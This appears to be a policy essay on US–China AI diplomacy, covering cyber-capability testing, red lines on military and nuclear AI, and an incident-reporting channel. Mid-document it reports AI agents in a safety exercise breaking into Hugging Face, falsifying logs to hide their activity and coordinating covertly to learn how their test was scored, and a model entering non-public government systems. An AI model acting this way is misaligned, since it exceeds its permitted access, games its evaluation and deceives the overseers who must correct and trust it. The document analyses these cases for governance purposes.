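China and the United States share the harm when the attacker is a criminal, because hospitals in both countries are exposed and a gang can use a model from either one. That changes when the attacker works for a government. Each state wants its own cyber forces to have the skill that the test measures, and a military laboratory could use the same test to see how well its new tool performs. The two governments could agree that hospitals are off limits to everyone, but that would be a red line and would need a separate negotiation.

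Whether the exchange strengthens the rival depends on which part of the test is shared. A competent laboratory could work out for itself most of what it would learn from the layout of the imitation network, the choice of volunteers and the scoring rules. Sharing the prompts and software that draw out a model's best performance is riskier, because a developer could build them into a product. The results are the most sensitive part. If the model broke in by finding an unknown flaw in software that real hospitals use, the test report would show how to attack them. Even a plain score for an unreleased model would reveal to the other government how far ahead or behind it was.

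Companies have already drawn this boundary themselves. After Mythos found the vulnerabilities, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to help other organisations repair their systems. By July 2026 the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. If American companies will not share such findings with Chinese organisations even for defensive purposes, officials are unlikely to share them in talks with a rival. The restriction might ease a little over time, because a flaw is much less useful to an attacker once most users have installed the repair. The two governments could then discuss how the model had found it, though they would still have to consider the users who never update their software.

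It is much easier for the US to check that safeguards work than it is for China. When a Chinese company publishes a model, US officials can download it and run the agreed test. Chinese officials cannot do the same with the strongest American systems. The US government restricts Mythos 5, the successor to the model that found the vulnerabilities, to approved American users, so China would have to take Washington's word that the model had been tested properly. A Chinese negotiator could fairly object to this imbalance.

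The testing itself puts the government that goes first at little disadvantage. A government that makes its own developers run the test protects its own hospitals whatever the other government does, so Sheehan's idea of parallel action suits this case. It should keep the exact questions secret, because developers who had seen them could train their models to pass. The two countries can share the method for designing the test while each writes its own questions.

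Acting on a bad result is harder, because a company that holds back a model loses time to competitors that do not, and exchanging best practices will not make up for that. Some companies accept the loss anyway. Anthropic declined to release Mythos publicly in April 2026, without any promise from China, and in June it released a version called Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. The delay was about two months, and Anthropic's model was strong enough to set off the new round of talks. A developer in second place, or one whose government believed that a few months could decide the race, would find the same delay much harder to accept.

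## Red lines for AI

Unlike an exchange of testing methods, a red line requires a government to give something up, because the government promises that some act will not happen and must answer for it if it does. Washington and Beijing have come close to agreeing on two such lines for AI. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must be involved in major military actions. The wording of either promise would give officials little basis for judging whether the other country had broken it.

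### What a usable line has to specify

In 2021, Rudd proposed that neither country attack the other's critical infrastructure with cyber weapons, but a one-sentence limit like this leaves much to settle. Negotiators would first have to decide whose actions it covers. It might bind only the armed forces and intelligence services, or each government might also answer for criminals on its territory and for companies that lose control of a model. The forbidden act could be breaking into a power company's control system, hiding software there for later use, or cutting the power. The limit also needs a threshold, since no government will treat a ten-minute outage in one town like a three-day outage across a province. Negotiators would also need to consider how the victim would detect a violation and trace it to its source. Finally, they would have to agree on the response, which could range from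 a demand for an explanation to retaliation.

What a red line prohibits affects how it can be enforced. A ban on hiding software in a network covers more of the danger than a ban on causing blackouts, but the victim may not find the software for years. A threat of retaliation suits an act that everyone can see and trace. If the culprit is in doubt, the same threat may lead a government to punish the wrong country, or to do nothing and look weak.

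The promises made in Lima and Shenzhen also differ from the red lines familiar from military crises, in which a government tries to limit its enemy, for example by threatening war if the enemy invades an ally. Biden, Trump and Xi were limiting their own forces, in places the other side can hardly see. If an American headquarters let software choose a target in a war with a third country, China would suffer no direct harm, and it is hard to say how it would respond to the broken promise.

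### Human control of nuclear weapons

The Lima statement is the clearer of the two, and both governments put it in their written accounts of the meeting. Under it, neither state may leave a decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine, and any instance would be a breach. The presidents did not say how either country would learn of a breach or respond to one.

The term "control" is imprecise because AI could enter the process well before the decision, for example by sifting satellite data for signs of a launch, estimating where a missile will land and ranking the possible replies. A president who has ten minutes and only the software's output to go on still makes the decision, so both countries could build such a system and keep their promise. A stricter version would list the steps that people must carry out without relying on a model's judgement, such as confirming an attack from the warning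 sensors.

The lack of a penalty for breaking the promise does little harm here. No leader wants a machine that can start a nuclear war without him, so each has a reason to comply whatever the other does. For the same reason, both presidents gave up very little by making the promise, so it is weak evidence that they or their successors could agree to give up something their militaries want.

Trump and Xi had an obvious opportunity to repeat the promise in Shenzhen. That day they issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin, reaffirming that nobody can win a nuclear war and promising a dialogue on nuclear risks. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points and mentions neither AI nor human control. Russia took no part in the Lima statement, which may explain the omission.

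### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

In a CNBC interview on 20 November, reported by Reuters, Bessent gave three versions of the new understanding. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first version covers every military decision, the second only major actions, and the third only the start of a major operation.

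The three versions would treat some existing weapons differently. Some warships can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. Bessent's first version would forbid that, while the other two would probably allow it. A commander who releases a swarm of drones to hunt tanks for two days would satisfy the third version at the moment of release, whatever the drones did afterwards.

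Beijing's account contains no military commitment. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This applies to all AI, so it is broader than anything Bessent described, but it is something Xi urged, not something the two men agreed on. At the White House talks on 24 September, he had already called for people to keep control of the technology, according to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). His November statement therefore neither confirms nor contradicts a new understanding about military operations. Xi may have agreed in conversation to something his officials preferred not to publish, or Bessent may have made a general remark sound more specific than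 it was.

Trump's remarks do not settle whether he and Xi had reached an agreement on AI. On the day of the meeting, he told NBC that they both favoured some limits on AI, at least minimal ones. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). The next day he told reporters at a briefing, "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us" (KJZZ, 2026, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*). He was describing future work on the same day that Bessent described a finished agreement. Neither government published a text after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither has explained how the agreement would work.

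It is also odd that a treasury secretary announced a limit on military operations. Bessent leads US relations with China and prepared the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) lists He and the foreign minister among the Chinese officials at the Shenzhen meeting, but no military officer. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission and Trump is commander in chief, so both could turn the promise into orders. Whoever drafted those orders would have to define "major" and "involved".

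"Major" could refer to the number of people an action kills, the kind of target, or the likelihood of escalation, and an action can be major by one measure but not another. An air raid on a militia in a third country might kill hundreds without bringing the United States and China any closer to war, while sinking one crewless boat near Taiwan might kill nobody and start a crisis. If the purpose is to prevent a war between the two countries, the threshold should depend on the risk of escalation. "Major" could then include any attack on the other country's forces, territory or satellites, however small.

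"Involved" is looser still. An officer who approves a hundred machine-chosen targets in an hour is involved in every decision, even with only about half a minute for each. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each shot. China's 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on such weapons defined them by five features, including that no human intervenes at any point in the mission and that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, so a drone with an off switch falls outside the definition.

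Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, worries most about that officer. He told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Unless somebody defines which decisions humans must make, he argued, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Liao also complained that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Working through such scenarios together would be a practical way for the two countries to define "major", much as Rudd wanted their security advisers to talk through a blockade of Taiwan.

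| Commitment | Actor | Forbidden act | Threshold | How a breach would come to light | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, 2024 | Both states | Leaving a decision to use nuclear weapons to AI | Any use | Not specified | Not specified |
| Shenzhen, in Bessent's account | Both states' armed forces, by implication | Taking military action with no human involved | "Major" in two of his three versions | Not specified | Not specified |
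| Shenzhen, in the Chinese readout | Both countries | None named; AI should stay under human control | None | Not specified | Not specified |

### Attacks on nuclear command and critical infrastructure

Other proposed red lines concern what one country does to the other, so a breach would at least have a victim. Triolo's list for the AI dialogue includes red lines on cyber operations and military escalation. The most urgent candidate is a ban on AI-enabled attacks against nuclear command systems, meaning the sensors, headquarters and communication links that leaders use to receive warning of an attack and send orders. Neither country gains from attacking these systems, because a government that suddenly loses touch with its nuclear forces may conclude that an attack has begun and fire while it still can.

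"AI-enabled" is a poor threshold for such a ban, because the victim may never learn whether a person or a model wrote the code, and an attack by human hackers would be just as dangerous. It would be simpler to forbid the attack whatever tool is used, and to address AI in the rules on who is responsible. An automated tool may go beyond the network its operators told it to enter, so each government could accept responsibility for everything its tools do, including intrusions nobody ordered. Otherwise, governments could excuse those intrusions by blaming the software.

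The prohibited act is harder to define. Both countries want to spy on each other's command networks, and an intruder copying files looks much like one preparing sabotage. Some satellites carry messages for both nuclear and conventional forces. Banning attacks on them would put useful wartime targets off limits, but exempting them would leave nuclear communications open to attack. Negotiators could list the protected systems, but that would show each military which systems the other depends on most.

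The United States and China already have a general rule on critical infrastructure. In 2015 a United Nations group that included American and Chinese experts agreed that states should not intentionally damage it through cyber operations. In 2024 US agencies said that Chinese state hackers had entered American energy, water and transport networks to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. Beijing denied it. Even if the accusation is true, the hackers arguably did not violate the 2015 wording, because they had not yet damaged anything. A bilateral red line could also forbid planting software in these networks for later disruption, but American cyber forces would have to give up the practice too.

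It can also be hard to tell whether a red line has been crossed. An outage may come from an attack, a faulty software update or a misconfigured AI system, and the victim often cannot tell which for days. KJZZ reported that Trump replaced the White House's cyber director this autumn after a growing number of technology outages in the United States. If crossing a red line meant retaliation, officials would be under pressure to name a culprit before engineers had found the cause.

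### The scientists' lines on loss of control

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the Track 2 series, and proposed five red lines. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They wrote that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. AI systems should also not "unduly" increase their own power and influence, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. They should not be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious losses, or to consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross any of the other lines.

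These red lines are more specific than anything the two governments have agreed to, but each names an AI system as the actor, and a system cannot answer to a foreign government. To make them an agreement between states, each government would have to promise that no developer on its territory will build or run such a system, and would need the legal power to keep that promise. Trump would probably resist. VOA reported that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

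The scientists also mixed limits on abilities with limits on conduct. The red lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception prohibit abilities, while the line on power prohibits actions. A developer can test for an ability before release, before it causes harm. But a capable coding model with access to its own weights and a rented server may well be able to copy them, so a strict reading could prohibit many ordinary products. Negotiators would have to decide whether a model counts as unable when only its safeguards stop it. A limit on conduct avoids this problem, but a breach is discovered only after the system has acted.

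Human approval raises the same difficulty here as in Shenzhen. If a model proposes thousands of changes to its successor and an engineer approves them all without being able to understand most of them, the developer has followed the wording of the red line but lost most of the oversight that the scientists wanted.

An accidental escape should also have different consequences from an attack. If a model escapes from a Chinese or American laboratory, the laboratory will know first, its own government later, and the rival government perhaps last. Threatening to punish the escape would give everyone who knows about it a reason to keep quiet. A more sensible rule would require the laboratory's government to stop the system and warn the other side, and would penalize only concealment.

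Some people would draw the line much earlier, at development. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. She was responding to a 22 November essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of systems a thousand times more capable than people in every field. A ban on building such systems would remove the need to wait and see how they behave. But the US and Chinese governments would need to agree on a definition of superintelligence, and Trump uses the word for all AI.

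### Whether red lines come first

Rudd put hard limits first, to make each side's gains easier for the other to accept. In AI, that would mean ruling out attacks on nuclear command before asking either country to accept the other's new data centres. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave red lines until technical exchange has rebuilt some trust. If diplomats began with limits, each side would suspect that some clause was meant to slow it down, and useful technical work might never start. Rudd could answer that his limits do not depend on trust, and that an accident is most likely to lead to a crisis in the early years, when the two sides know least about each other's systems.

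Whether technical exchanges need to come before agreement on a red line depends on the subject. Biden and Xi agreed on a line for nuclear weapons six months after the Geneva talks had gone badly. They did not need a successful exchange first, because officials did not have to compare test results to know what a nuclear launch is. For a line on self-replication, specialists would have to meet first, because the two governments cannot tell which models have crossed it until they share a method of testing for it. Neither argument fits cyberattacks on infrastructure well, because the main obstacle is that both militaries want the option, and talks on model testing will not change that.

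Rudd's later preference for procedures over hard limits narrows the disagreement. Officials can agree on whom to call about a suspected breach, and how soon the other side must answer, before they agree on exactly what a breach is. MacCarthy and Schonander should find such procedures easier to accept than a limit on models, because they don't restrict anyone's technology.

### Whether a vague line is worse than none

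Suppose Chinese drones sink a crewless American boat during a crisis near Taiwan. An officer had approved the patrol but not the attack. Washington says a machine has carried out a major military action on its own. Beijing replies that an officer was involved and that sinking a crewless boat is not major. The Shenzhen understanding adds to the dispute over the boat a second one over whether Xi broke his word to Trump, which makes it harder for either leader to back down. Before the crisis, the promise may also have reassured each side more than it should have. On this view, the two leaders should have announced nothing until they had agreed on definitions.

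The argument for a vague red line is that states won't negotiate definitions until they have made a commitment. The 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea offers some support. The two navies could not settle on a minimum distance between ships, so they left it out, but the agreement still reduced dangerous encounters. The omission did limited damage because the agreement banned specific acts, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships to simulate an attack, and the same officers from both navies met every year to discuss what had gone wrong.

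Shenzhen has neither of those advantages so far, and Lima's record since 2024 is mixed. If Bessent is right, Trump and Xi built on Lima by extending the principle from nuclear weapons to other military operations. But the wording changed from "control" to "involved", and nobody has defined either word. The objection would become much more serious if either military began to plan on the assumption that the other's weapons will not fire without a human decision. For now the vagueness does little harm, because neither military is likely to do that on the basis of a television interview.

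The two governments also have opportunities to do this work. They agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship, according to Xinhua, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A single sentence published in English and Chinese, with a short list of the actions that count as major, would answer most of the objection.

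## Communication channels for AI incidents

If an American or Chinese AI system crosses a red line by accident, its government needs a quick way to tell the other side. The promises in Lima and Shenzhen do not include one. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, almost three years after their presidents first agreed to official talks on AI risk. By early December they had not announced which offices would run it.

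### From Woodside to Washington

On 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. They also restored military contacts that China had cut off in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The AI talks lasted one day, 14 May 2024, in Geneva. The Chinese delegation used part of the day to object to US export controls, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They had not held a second round when Biden left office.

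Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, a month after Claude Mythos Preview had given both governments a new reason to worry about cyberattacks. Economic officials then worked out the details. Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI at the end of a report otherwise about trade. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel. Trump and Xi approved it during Xi's state visit to Washington, and the White House published the outcome late on 25 September.

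A recent scare may have added urgency. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, retells a CNN report of 18 September about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. During the US–Iran conflict in the spring, an American military analyst used a chatbot to process intelligence on the ship, and the resulting report wrongly said it was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. The commentary infers from the dates that the scare led to the channel, but neither government has linked the two, and Trump and Xi had agreed to discuss AI four months before CNN's story.

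### The American and Chinese texts

The two governments described the September agreement in separate texts, which both outline a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents in little detail. The White House wrote that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same outcome but uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The next meeting is due by November according to the American text and in November according to the Chinese one.

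The American version refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese version to "AI-related incidents", which could affect what the channel covers. In the cargo ship case, a chatbot made a factual error and officers nearly acted on it. That is plainly an AI-related incident, but it is less clear whether it is an SI incident, because no model escaped or attacked anything. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent later described the channel as a way for either government to swiftly report a serious incident involving its own SI models. An American lawyer could argue that a mistaken intelligence report does not qualify, and the Pentagon would have good reason to agree, although Beijing would want to hear about that kind of error more than almost any other.

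Neither text obliges anyone to use the channel. As Berkowitz notes, it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it or what each side would tell the other. Both countries have accepted a firmer duty under the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments negotiated after the Soviet Union was slow to admit the Chernobyl disaster. A state must report at once any accident that could spread radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. That threshold is also a matter of judgement, but a state that fails to report such an accident breaches the convention, and each state must name a point of contact.

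### Whether the November round took place

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Her answer suggests that the foreign ministry does not run the dialogue.

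Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the talks. Trump and Xi did discuss AI there, but their meeting does not seem to have counted as the promised exchange. Five days after the summit, an article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin still described the next round as due that month. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave the date as 27 November and reported that preparations fell under the two countries' trade consultations. Neither government appears to have announced that this round took place. Officials may have met without publicity or postponed it.

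There is no public sign that anyone staffs the channel either. On 17 November EconoTimes found nothing in official statements about who would answer an alert or what either side should do after receiving one. Two months is not long for these governments, which agreed in May to set up the Board of Trade and first convened it, by video, on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But delay is riskier for the AI channel than for tariff talks, because an accident may happen before anyone is ready to answer an alert.

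### How an alert would travel

Companies run most of the models, so an alert would usually begin with one of them. Triolo told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Congress has not passed such a law. California has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to a state office since January 2026, usually within 15 days. The state defines these incidents largely by deaths, injuries or catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not count. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. They fit a company that has suffered a break-in better than one whose model has broken into another network.

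Officials would then decide whether to pass the report on. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an autonomous agent (a program that uses an AI model to act by itself) accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that closes a hospital.

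These triggers can conflict. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a notice, but Chan's probably would not have. Yet a foreign program inside a government database looks like espionage, and the affected government would want an explanation.

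Triolo's trigger could also produce many notices. Huxiu cites a British research group that counted 306 cases of AI systems acting out of control in July, though most presumably did not involve both countries. Chan's trigger would produce fewer notices, but by the time an attack has closed a hospital, that country's government already knows about it and may be blaming someone. The two governments could send urgent alerts for serious harm and report lesser intrusions in a weekly written summary, which would also give staff practice before a crisis.

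According to Huxiu, the two sides have not settled who would judge whether an incident threatens national security, and Beijing insists on reciprocity because it does not want Washington to set the definition alone. If each government judges only its own incidents, it can always find a reason not to report them. Each side should therefore have the right to ask the other about an incident it has noticed and to get an answer within a fixed time.

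Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides possible incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is much better suited to accidents. A government that has ordered an attack won't report it, although it may use the channel to deny responsibility. Attacks by criminals fall in between, since both governments may want to catch the culprits but neither likes to admit that they operated from its territory.

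The first message should be short enough to send within hours and cover what happened and when, whether the system is still running, whether a government directed it, and who can answer questions. Triolo expects this work to require dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The US Treasury leads the dialogue but does not supervise AI laboratories, so a duty officer there would have to find an expert at another agency before answering a technical question. The State Department has more relevant experience. Its risk reduction centre has exchanged notices with Moscow around the clock since the late 1980s, at first about missiles and, under a 2013 agreement, also about cyber incidents.

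Technical staff would then exchange the facts the victim needs to stop the damage, such as the internet addresses and accounts the system used and any software it left behind. Chan suggests starting with technical information that is not sensitive, but this will not always be possible. A warning about an unknown software flaw carries the same risk as sharing the results of a cyber test, so the sender might have to wait to describe the flaw until the manufacturer has a fix ready, and meanwhile tell the victim which machines to disconnect.

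Only a few incidents should be raised with the US and Chinese leaders. Sisson proposes telling both leaders quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. A president may then have to decide what to do before engineers know what went wrong, so the message has to separate what the sender knows from what the sender is guessing.

### The Hugging Face attack, had the target been Chinese

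In July 2026, during a safety exercise, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the agents attacked ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face, and the incident channel already existed. The dates are those of the real attack, as given in August in OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage.

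| Date | What happened | What Washington could have told Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents break into the platform | Nothing, because OpenAI had not traced the attack to its agents |
| 16 July | The platform announces the break-in | That it would ask American companies about it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | The probable source, and which addresses and accounts to block |
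| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, publish their findings | How many agents took part, and their probable motive |

No reporting law would have produced an alert in the first week, because OpenAI had nothing to report. It learned who was behind the break-in four days after the victim announced it. Beijing would therefore have used the channel first, to ask whether any American company recognised the traffic. If US officials had asked every large laboratory that question on 16 July, OpenAI might have searched its records sooner. Bessent describes the channel as a way for a government to report on its own models, but in this case the other government would have needed to use it to ask questions.

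On 20 July Washington would have had to choose between sending a notice based on uncertain information and waiting. Officials who followed Chan's trigger might have sent nothing, because a break-in at a website for developers does not force hospitals to close, but Triolo's trigger would have required a notice. Under Sisson's test, the matter would have gone to the two presidents only if the agents had tampered with models that a power company or an army later downloaded.

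The notice would also have been hard to believe. Chinese investigators would have found a large, coordinated intrusion from the United States with falsified logs, which is roughly what they would expect from an American intelligence agency. A guilty government would also say that a private company had lost control of a test. Because the agents had tampered with the logs, ModelScope could not have relied on its own records to check the story, and the best evidence would have been in OpenAI's records.

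METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. In the hypothetical case, those messages would have been the strongest proof that no government had ordered the attack, but they would also have shown Beijing how the agents worked together and which methods succeeded. Outside investigators could have read the messages and reported only what bore on responsibility. The actual investigators' findings came more than five weeks after OpenAI traced the attack. Beijing would have spent those weeks deciding how to respond, with a state visit approaching.

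### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China already have crisis lines, but these have often failed. The two presidents have had a direct telephone link since 1998. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew many Chinese commanders personally, but his aide John Keefe recalled in *Anatomy of the EP-3 Incident* (2002) that the embassy spent about twelve hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official.

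The two defence ministries added their own telephone link in 2008. Kurt Campbell complained in 2021 that the few times Washington had used such a hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

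The calls failed for different reasons. In 2001 Chinese officials probably would not speak until their leaders had settled on a position. A duty officer with authority to acknowledge a message and pass on facts would reduce that problem. In 2023 Beijing refused the call as a show of anger, so better staffing would not have helped. Written notices might get through even then, because a government can read one without appearing to reward the sender with a conversation.

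An AI accident may also give the government receiving the call more reason to answer. Prueher wanted the crew back and Austin wanted to explain a shootdown, so in both cases the caller needed something from Beijing. But a government whose networks are under attack from a runaway system needs information from the caller.

The balloon is a less encouraging precedent for the sender. American forces had tracked it for several days before the Pentagon disclosed it on 2 February. China said the next day that it was a civilian research airship that had blown off course. Washington did not believe it, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing. An earlier warning might not have convinced anyone either, but an explanation given only after discovery sounds like an excuse. The same would apply to an accident at an AI laboratory, which is a reason to send notice early, even when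 the facts are uncertain.

### The case against talking

Some sceptics fear that an incident channel would expose American weaknesses. A rival's intelligence service could learn from a notice that a laboratory had lost control of a system, how long the laboratory took to detect the problem, and something about what the system can do. American companies have the most capable unreleased models, so they would probably have more to reveal. Trump had a related worry in September. He agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times.

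Proponents can answer that the notice may add little to what the rival will learn anyway. In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the break-in within days and the investigators published within weeks, so an early, limited notice would mostly have changed when Beijing learned the facts. This reply is weaker for an accident inside a military programme, where the victim may know nothing and the sender has far more to hide. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but that whether it lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could begin by agreeing not to publish each other's notices.

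Another objection is that Beijing could prolong talks without conceding anything while Washington postponed new restrictions to protect them. China has a motive to do this. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that stopping the spiral of export controls is very important for China and that Xi's team should negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier parts of Trump's administration. The more Washington values a channel, the more Beijing gains by threatening to close it, as it did with the military contacts in 2022.

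So far the American government has not held back chip controls to protect talks on AI incidents. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures, but Xi still met Trump and promised more cooperation on AI. Huxiu also reports that Greer had kept chip controls off the agenda in September. This is only one test, and the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The sceptics will have a much stronger case if Washington begins to delay chip rules to save a meeting about incident reports.

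McGuire favours tighter chip controls, so his support is more telling than that of people who want broad cooperation. He told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that the September result may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. But he thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University similarly wants only a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

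A channel also cannot prevent an accident, as Abiri points out in Caixin. He argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. That would bring them back to testing and to whether either government is willing to delay its own companies.

Proponents have done least to answer the objection that a channel could make silence dangerous. Once it exists, a government that suffers an AI attack and receives no warning may conclude that the attack was deliberate, because an innocent rival would have called. In the Hugging Face case, that conclusion would have been wrong for a week. Christopher LaRoche warns, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. The two governments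 could reduce the risk by stating in advance that a developer may need days to recognise its own system, and that silence during that period is not evidence of a deliberate attack. They would also need to know that the line works. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline have long sent test messages every hour, so each side finds out quickly if the other has stopped answering.

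## How open competition affects the agreed areas

An incident channel is useful only if both governments keep answering it while they compete over chips. Rudd's framework depends on their doing so. The main threat is linkage, in which a government refuses to make progress in one area without concessions in another. China has twice suspended talks with Washington because of Taiwan. So far, it has not openly broken off AI talks because of chip controls, although it has used those talks to complain about the controls.

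### What the two countries compete over

Washington bans sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China. According to Reuters, Bessent said after Shenzhen that the best chip Chinese companies could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that they had ordered few of them because China is building its own chips. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen models on in-house chips.

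The two countries also compete for customers abroad. American companies mostly sell access to closed models, while most Chinese developers win users by publishing theirs. Each government prefers technical standards that suit its own industry, even though a shared standard for testing models would help both.

Competition for researchers and their institutions already affects safety work. Triolo wrote in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, mid-2025) that Washington had blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, making it harder for them to attend international conferences. Rudd would accept a blacklist as ordinary competition, but it may keep away scientists whom a safety dialogue needs.

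### When Beijing has suspended talks

| Date | Dispute | China's response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Cancelled three sets of military talks; suspended cooperation on climate, drugs and other subjects | Climate talks resumed that November, military contacts a year later |
| May 2024 | US chip controls | Objected to them at the AI talks in Geneva | No second round under Biden |
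| July 2024 | US arms sales to Taiwan | Suspended arms-control talks | No resumption under Biden |
| December 2024 | Wider US chip controls | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | The month-old Lima statement on nuclear weapons stood |
| October 2025 | US controls on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Imposed sweeping controls on rare earths | A trade truce within weeks |
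| November 2026 | US rule on overseas data centres | Threatened countermeasures | The Shenzhen summit went ahead |

The 2022 case is the most damaging to Rudd's framework. Climate change is his usual example of an area of cooperation, yet Beijing suspended climate talks within days of Pelosi's visit, despite the shared interest. A few months without climate meetings does little immediate harm, however, which made the talks easy to give up. Closing an incident channel would be riskier, because China could need a warning the following week.

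The arms-control talks had met only once, in November 2023, before China suspended them in July 2024. Its foreign ministry said that American arms sales had spoiled the political atmosphere. Xi still joined Biden in the Lima statement four months later, but the suspension had closed the forum in which their officials might have worked out what the statement required.

At Geneva, China kept talking and used the meeting to press its complaint, which is a milder form of linkage. No second round followed, and nobody outside the two governments knows whether the chip controls were the reason. Washington has linked subjects too. In 2023, Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because of a Chinese balloon, and that delayed talks on every subject.

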